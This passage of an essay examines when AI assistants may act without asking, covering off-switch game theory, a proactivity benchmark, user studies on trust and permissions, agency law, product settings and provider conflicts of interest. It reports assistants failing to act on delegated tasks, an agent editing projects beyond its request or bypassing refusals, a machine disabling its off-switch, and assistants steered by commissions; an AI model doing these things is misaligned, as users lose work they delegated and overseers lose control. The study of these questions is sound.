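The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

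| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even an assistant serving a perfectly rational person can have a reason to act without asking her.

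The reason disappears if the assistant can tell her which code it has. She can then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. An assistant should therefore give its evidence along with its question. "Shall I accept this project?" is much more useful to Lena with the contract's penalty clause attached.

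More information can also make an assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which informing the person better, or adding a limited channel for messages, has this effect on the best-performing assistant. They also show that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer to her.

A predictive assistant might seem to be approaching that point as it reads more of Lena's messages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limitation of their game, in which the person's choice is the machine's only source of information. A machine with another source, such as Lena's inbox, might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

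*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the game and requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about other acts. Non-Archimedean utilities represent values that no amount of some lesser value can outweigh. The revised game comes closer to what a user needs, because when Lena tells her assistant to stop, it should stop, however well it can predict what she likes.

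### Can current assistants judge the moment?

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a test in which an assistant helps a simulated user for seven to ten simulated days. In one of its ten scenarios, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good assistant works out that Jordan also needs a £10 cable. The right next step depends on which of three versions of Jordan it is helping. One wants to approve every action, another lets the assistant save a plan but not buy anything, and the third has authorised the £160 purchase.

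Oh and colleagues tested 23 configurations, each pairing one of nine language models with software that gives it tools and memory. They scored each assistant on how well it did the work, whether it dealt with urgent tasks first and put off others, and whether it went as far as the user wanted (preparing something, suggesting it or carrying it out).

| Averages for each model | Quality of the work, out of 100 | Timing correct | Went as far as the user wanted |
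|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| The other eight models | Below 65.1 | Below 20% | 39% to 51% |

The timing scores understate how often the assistants chose the urgent task. To pass, an assistant had to choose that task and explicitly postpone the other one, so it failed if it didn't mention the other task. Across all configurations, the assistants chose the urgent task 44% of the time but postponed the other only 11% of the time. In the main tests, the models' step-by-step reasoning was off. Setting it to the maximum for GPT 5.6 Sol raised its timing score from 10% to 17% but barely changed how often it went as far as the user wanted.

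The assistants often did too little. When the user had delegated a task completely, 77% of attempts ended without the assistant validly trying to carry it out. Even for Claude Opus 5, the figure was 46%. So a low score in the last column doesn't mean an assistant kept exceeding its authority.

When language models rated how much a user would trust each assistant, they mostly missed these mismatches. Their ratings followed the quality of the work much more closely than whether the assistant had respected the user's wishes. A company that relied on such ratings could easily approve an assistant that does excellent work without the user's permission.

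### What thirty people made of it

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to read 14 scenarios and answer as if they were the user. Participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work only 26.7% of the time, but accepted help prepared while they slept 97.8% of the time, even if they would have to correct it in the morning. When immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and didn't put a deadline at risk, 64.4% still preferred the overnight version. One participant who preferred immediate help pointed out that a sleeping user can't correct the assistant partway through a job.

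The scenarios about unrequested action are closer to Lena's problem. In one, the user has told an assistant always to ask before adding a language review session to the calendar. On day 2 it asks first. On day 4 it adds a 15-minute session without asking and tells the user afterwards. The details are correct and the session doesn't clash with anything. When an assistant switched like this from following the user's wishes to not following them, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, and it rose by only 1.27 points when the assistant switched back.

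When the assistant behaved well, then badly, then well again, participants' trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. They still rated the final action 4.71 for appropriateness, so they could recognize that the assistant had behaved properly without trusting it to do so again.

Participants were also willing to give up some quality for control. When the user required approval, 68.3% of choices favoured an assistant that asked first but did incomplete work over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had delegated the task, only 15% favoured incomplete work done without asking over complete work that came with an unnecessary question. People mostly put up with the unnecessary question, but one participant stopped trusting an assistant that asked twice more after the user had told it not to.

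The scenarios were small and hypothetical, and the participants were students and professionals who already knew language models well. In the trust scenarios, the assistant also broke an explicit instruction, so the fall in trust is evidence about disobedience more than about initiative. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, say that people typically want little initiative from a system at first and accept more as they get to know it. But none of the 13 datasets and studies that Tang and colleagues compared followed individual people over the long term, so they don't show whether an assistant's initiative leaves its users better off after a year.

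Lena's assistant can still use the finding about timing. The client wants an answer by Friday, and Lena is busy on Wednesday afternoon. The assistant can read the contract overnight, find the penalty clause and draft two replies, one accepting the project and one declining it. On Thursday morning, Lena can read the drafts and send either one or neither.

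## What does a user authorise when an assistant may take the initiative?

After a few weeks of finding good drafts in the morning, Lena gives her assistant a broad authorisation: "You can handle my scheduling without asking me." The next day another client asks whether she is free from February to July for a project in Leeds. The assistant could call this scheduling, since the answer will fill or clear six months of her calendar, but Lena would be astonished to hear it described that way.

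### Four conditions for consent

In medical ethics, consent is valid if the patient has the capacity to decide, knows enough about the procedure and agrees freely, as Pistilli and Trevelin explain in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025). European data protection law also requires consent to be specific to a purpose and lets people withdraw it at any time. Pistilli and Trevelin mainly discuss the data that companies use to train AI, but a standing permission for an assistant raises similar problems. Lena clearly has capacity, so the remaining questions are whether she knows enough, whether she agrees freely, how specific her permission is and whether she can withdraw it.

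Lena's permission can be valid even though she doesn't know what her assistant will do with it. Unlike a patient, who can ask a surgeon what an operation will involve, she can't find out in advance, because nobody knows yet and the permission is meant to cover things she hasn't thought of. People give human secretaries permissions like this all the time, and it seems to be enough if they know what kind of act they are allowing and how badly it could go wrong.

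A user is less likely to know what the assistant can work out about her. Pistilli and Trevelin describe how the American retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A father complained that his teenage daughter was getting advertisements for baby products, and later found out that she was pregnant. When Lena let her assistant read her calendar, she knew it would see her appointments, but she had no reason to expect it to estimate how likely she was to leave her job.

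Lena gave her permission freely, since the assistant also worked well enough when she approved each change herself. That would be less clear if the company offered the assistant only with broad permissions, or if her employer expected everyone to use it. Refusing also gets harder over time. After relying on the assistant for every deadline for two years, she might click "agree" on almost any new terms.

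Scope is harder to define because one request can lead to many acts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a restaurant. The agent gives her address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and it tries another. The user may get the dinner she authorised, but the agent chose the steps, and a restaurant she never visits now has her address.

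Lena can also tell the assistant to stop, but by then it may have passed part of the job to another company's agent. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the second agent may carry on as if she still agreed. Her assistant would need to keep track of everyone it had instructed so that it could tell them to stop, and even then it couldn't take back a refusal that a client had already read.

Asking the user about every step would avoid some of these problems, but Jenkins and colleagues expect people to click through the requests as they do cookie banners. They suggest that an agent could learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path. They admit it is still unclear how big a departure should trigger a question.

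### What a human secretary could do

Suppose Lena had said the same sentence to a human secretary, Tom. Under agency law, Tom has actual authority to do something if, given what Lena has said or done towards him, he reasonably believes at the time that she wants him to do it. She doesn't need to list every act, so if she asks him to arrange a trip, he can normally phone the hotel.

The test depends on what Tom believes Lena wants, but a predictive assistant could not pass it just by forecasting what she will want. Tom's belief has to rest on what she has communicated to him. If he overhears her telling a friend that she is bored, he may guess correctly that she will want to leave by spring and still have no authority to turn down her work. His belief also has to be about what she wants now, and an 80% forecast about the spring is about what she will want later.

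Lena's silence can extend Tom's authority. If he declines speaking invitations for her every week, tells her each time and never hears an objection, he can reasonably conclude that she wants him to continue. An AI assistant could reasonably draw the same conclusion only if Lena reads what it tells her.

Apparent authority protects outsiders. If Lena has introduced Tom to clients as the person who arranges her work, a client may reasonably believe that he can accept a project for her, even if she has privately told him not to. The client can then hold her to the agreement, although she didn't consent to it. Lena, rather than the client, bears the risk of Tom's disobedience, and she can hold him responsible for it.

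These rules don't fit software perfectly. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, point out that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so Lena's assistant can't be her legal agent. The assistant also has no money to compensate her with. Ordinary agency law probably wouldn't require the company behind the assistant to be loyal to her either, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly.

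Actual authority still works as a standard for the assistant, because we can ask what Tom could reasonably have understood from the same words. Apparent authority is harder to apply. A client who deals with Tom knows that he isn't Lena and can ask whether he has checked with her. But an AI agent usually logs in with its user's own credentials, so a bank or client sees only the user and can't refuse a request that exceeds what she allowed. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry short-lived credentials that the user could revoke immediately and that show whom they act for, which company runs them and what the user has authorised.

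If we judge the assistant by what Tom could have understood, Lena's sentence covers some steps and not others:

| Step | Does "handle my scheduling" cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Move Tuesday's team meeting to Wednesday | Yes | Anyone would call this scheduling, and she can move it back |
| Read her work calendar and a client's email to find a date | Yes | The assistant can't do the job otherwise |
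| Draft a reply declining the Leeds project and leave it for her | Probably | Nothing reaches the client unless she sends it |
| Decline the Leeds project | No, ask her | This is a decision about her work, and she may not be able to reverse it |
| Read her messages to her sister to estimate whether she will leave her job | No, ask her | She never mentioned this purpose |
| Tell a client that she may be moving on | No, ask her | It reveals a guess about her that she hasn't seen herself |
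| Move meetings after she says "leave my diary alone this week" | No | She has withdrawn the permission for now |

A fresh question can also settle more than one case. If Lena answers, "No, and nothing else outside London this year", the assistant may also turn down the next project in Manchester, because it would be following a decision she has made.

### Do people set limits when they can?

Lena could avoid some of these questions by writing rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested how well this works in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a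 $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

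| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for permission, on average | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest excess actions, although only the difference from the first group remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of their rules postponed the decision, since 114 of the 140 required the assistant to ask. When it asked about an excess action, people agreed two-thirds of the time. Only 15 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead did so automatically.

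These numbers need careful reading because Yan counted an action as excessive if the assigned task didn't call for it, even if the participant wanted it. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about one such action, phoning the airport to confirm the flight, said yes. They may have thought it was a good idea, and by saying yes they authorised it. The day was also imaginary, so no participant actually lost $25.

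Some of the gap probably arises because people who had ruled out access to private information were never asked whether the assistant could read private messages. Those who were asked were probably more relaxed about it, and 17 of those 23 people agreed. But across all 35 people who wrote rules, including two whose rules allowed it automatically, the assistant still read the messages in 54% of cases, compared with 35% when people had to approve every action.

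More worryingly, the rule-writers approved 24 of the 56 excess actions that the assistant referred to them under their "ask" rules, although they had said beforehand that it should never take those actions. They may have changed their minds, as competent people can, or they may have clicked without thinking. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every excess use without blocking any necessary action, but only ten of the 35 chose one. They couldn't have known in advance that it would work so well, and anyone setting a general rule faces the same difficulty.

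Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. A company therefore can't rely on users' reports of feeling in control to show that its permission settings work.

Yan suggests an assistant could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one person. For actions that users can reverse, it could give them a short countdown to cancel. The countdown would be fine for moving a meeting if Lena is at her desk, but if she is asleep, the assistant would be treating her silence as permission.

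### When a click is not a preference

Users may approve an agent's requests without considering them, so an assistant that learns rules from approvals may learn rules its users don't want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third of those 107 said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that an agent shouldn't take it alone to mean that the user wants the same decision in future.

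Even a sincere approval may not cover everything it makes possible. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee had not asked for. Lena's assistant could do the same, because it needs access to her whole calendar to move one meeting.

A refusal can be just as unclear. Another interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and continued the task in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues want systems to distinguish between a user refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Suppose Lena says, "Don't decline Leeds." If the assistant then offers the client a start date in May, knowing that the client needs someone in February, it has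 followed her instruction literally but still lost her the project.

In the survey, 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Most were presumably thinking of coding agents, which rarely need such access, so the result is weak evidence of what Lena would accept. But an assistant that forecasts her career from her messages needs the kind of access that many experienced users refuse.

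### What current products let people switch off

Products already act with very different amounts of supervision. In their makers' own examples, OpenAI's dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet wait for the user's approval before dealing with money. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues write in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) that dots and Meta's Muse can also find the best connection and book the flight without supervision. When someone opens an interactive session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the default is now for a classifier to approve what it does, so the user doesn't have to.

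In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited the settings that companies documented for 30 AI products. They left a product out of the count for any control that wouldn't make sense for it.

| What the user can do | Products that offer it |
|---|---|
| Limit which apps, sites and files an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before an agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
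| Pause or delete scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 |
| Revoke an agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |
| Turn off personalisation based on other data | 11 of 28 |
| Stop proactive suggestions and background AI | 8 of 24 |

Users can require approval for actions in about two-thirds of these products, but can stop unprompted suggestions in only a third. The companies documented the default for 40% of the settings, so people often can't tell what an assistant will do if they change nothing. The audit relied on the companies' documentation and didn't test whether the settings work, and it may have missed controls that appear only after logging in. It lists no separate control for seeing or correcting a forecast, though users might be able to see the forecast by making a legal request for their data.

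Kochar and colleagues propose finer choices. A user could keep an agent available but forbid it to start anything, including reminders and suggestions. Or she could let it take the initiative within its current job but not enter new applications or take on new roles. "Scheduling" in Lena's sentence would then keep the meaning it had when she said it.

They also built a prototype that deals with permissions going out of date. Suppose a user signs up for an assistant that can read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool for sending email and another for tracking behaviour. The prototype compares each tool with a record of what the user originally agreed to, and keeps the new ones off until she approves them. This seems a clear improvement on letting her original consent cover whatever the company adds. It wouldn't help if the company improved the assistant's forecasts,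 though, because the assistant would still be reading the same calendar with the same tool.

### What developers tell their models to do

Settings don't cover every conflict, so companies also publish general rules for their models. OpenAI updated its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as describing the foundation as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new part explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer.

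OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The company treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, which mostly favours the user's present self. If Alice asks for a burger, her request is better evidence of what she wants than three years of salad orders. Her history matters when she says only "order me some dinner".

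But the word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, and "what matters to them" could describe Alice's health as easily as her burger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which a user's memories strongly supported one answer and her latest instruction supported the opposite would be more useful here.

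In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic also asks the model to look beyond the literal request to the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. Claude is asked to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term flourishing. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. It should judge a person's reliance on it by whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

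So Anthropic also leaves the decision with the present self, but it gives the idealised self more weight in judging what kind of relationship the assistant should encourage. Claude might ask Alice whether she still wants her old rule about food, then order the burger. Under either company's rules, an assistant could raise a subject with Lena because of a forecast, but it could not decline Leeds on the authority of her predicted self.

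Published rules describe what a company is aiming for, and models don't always comply, as the tests by Oh and colleagues showed.

### Who else gains from the forecast?

So far, the assistant has had no reason to prefer one of Lena's possible futures to another, but its provider may well have one. Suppose the assistant predicts that she would like to see a career coach and can book a session without asking. If she stands to gain or lose 6 units, as when it moved her dentist's appointment, it should book only when the chance that she wants the session is above 50%. Now suppose the coach pays the provider a fee, and the provider's training counts each booking as worth an extra 3 units. The threshold falls to 25%. The forecasts haven't changed, and the coach may be excellent, but the assistant will now book sessions that Lena probably doesn't want.

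A provider can also profit from choosing what to forecast. An assistant might predict when Lena will want a new phone, a holiday or a bigger flat, but never when she will want to cancel a subscription. Even if every forecast were perfectly calibrated, she would still end up with more of the wishes that cost money. If the assistant also influences what she wants, as in Carroll and colleagues' examples, the provider has a reason to encourage the most profitable wishes.

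Amazon has this kind of conflict of interest, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. Its Alexa for Shopping agent uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy things, including from other shops. Amazon gains by keeping the customer in its app and could steer her towards its advertising partners. It doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. This shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer customers, but not that it does so.

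The same advice can be helpful or exploitative depending on whom it serves. Jenkins and colleagues imagine an agent that tells someone to stand up. If it does so because her vital signs suggest a health risk, it is looking after her. If its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules about her behaviour, it may be manipulating her. She would have trouble telling which was happening, because the message on her phone is the same in both cases.

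### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues would respond with a legal duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. It would fall on the companies that develop and run agents, and would require them to act in the user's best interests within the task she has delegated. They think this needs new legislation, and would start with healthcare and finance. The duty would have four parts:

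1. Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could affect the agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
2. They would not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to something else.
4. They would get her explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive fields that the law would define.

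Disclosure alone wouldn't help Lena much. She might learn that the coach pays a fee, but she wouldn't see the cheaper coaches the assistant passed over. The second part would help more, since it limits what the company may do even if she never reads a notice. The third could apply to the forecast itself. Lena shared her calendar so the assistant could arrange meetings, and using it to predict her career goes beyond that instruction, so the company would need to ask her first.

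One objection is that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may want the referral fees. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that hospitals and financial firms manage similar conflicts, and that duties to patients and clients sometimes override duties to shareholders. This is a fair answer for businesses that charge their users, but a company that earns most of its money from advertising would probably have to change its business model to comply. Some people would see that as a benefit of the proposal.

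Enforcement is a bigger problem. A customer who pays £15 too much for a hotel won't know that the agent hid a better one, and wouldn't sue over £15 if she did. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, and also want companies to report serious incidents to the US Federal Trade Commission. But a small bias across a million bookings may never produce a serious incident. Regulators would probably need to run the same request with and without a commercial partner among the options and compare the agent's choices.

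Requiring an assistant to seek explicit consent has its own weakness, because people often agree to what an assistant proposes, as Yan's participants did. The requirement would work better if the assistant asked rarely and said what it stood to gain.

A loyal company would also have to decide which version of Lena to serve. An assistant with no commissions or advertisers could sincerely conclude that leaving her job would be best for her, and turn down the Leeds project to make that easier. A duty to act in her best interests might even encourage this, unless the law made clear that the duty gives the company no power to decide for her. The fourth part of the proposal could require the assistant to ask her first, but only if the law counted turning down a six-month project as a high-stakes action.
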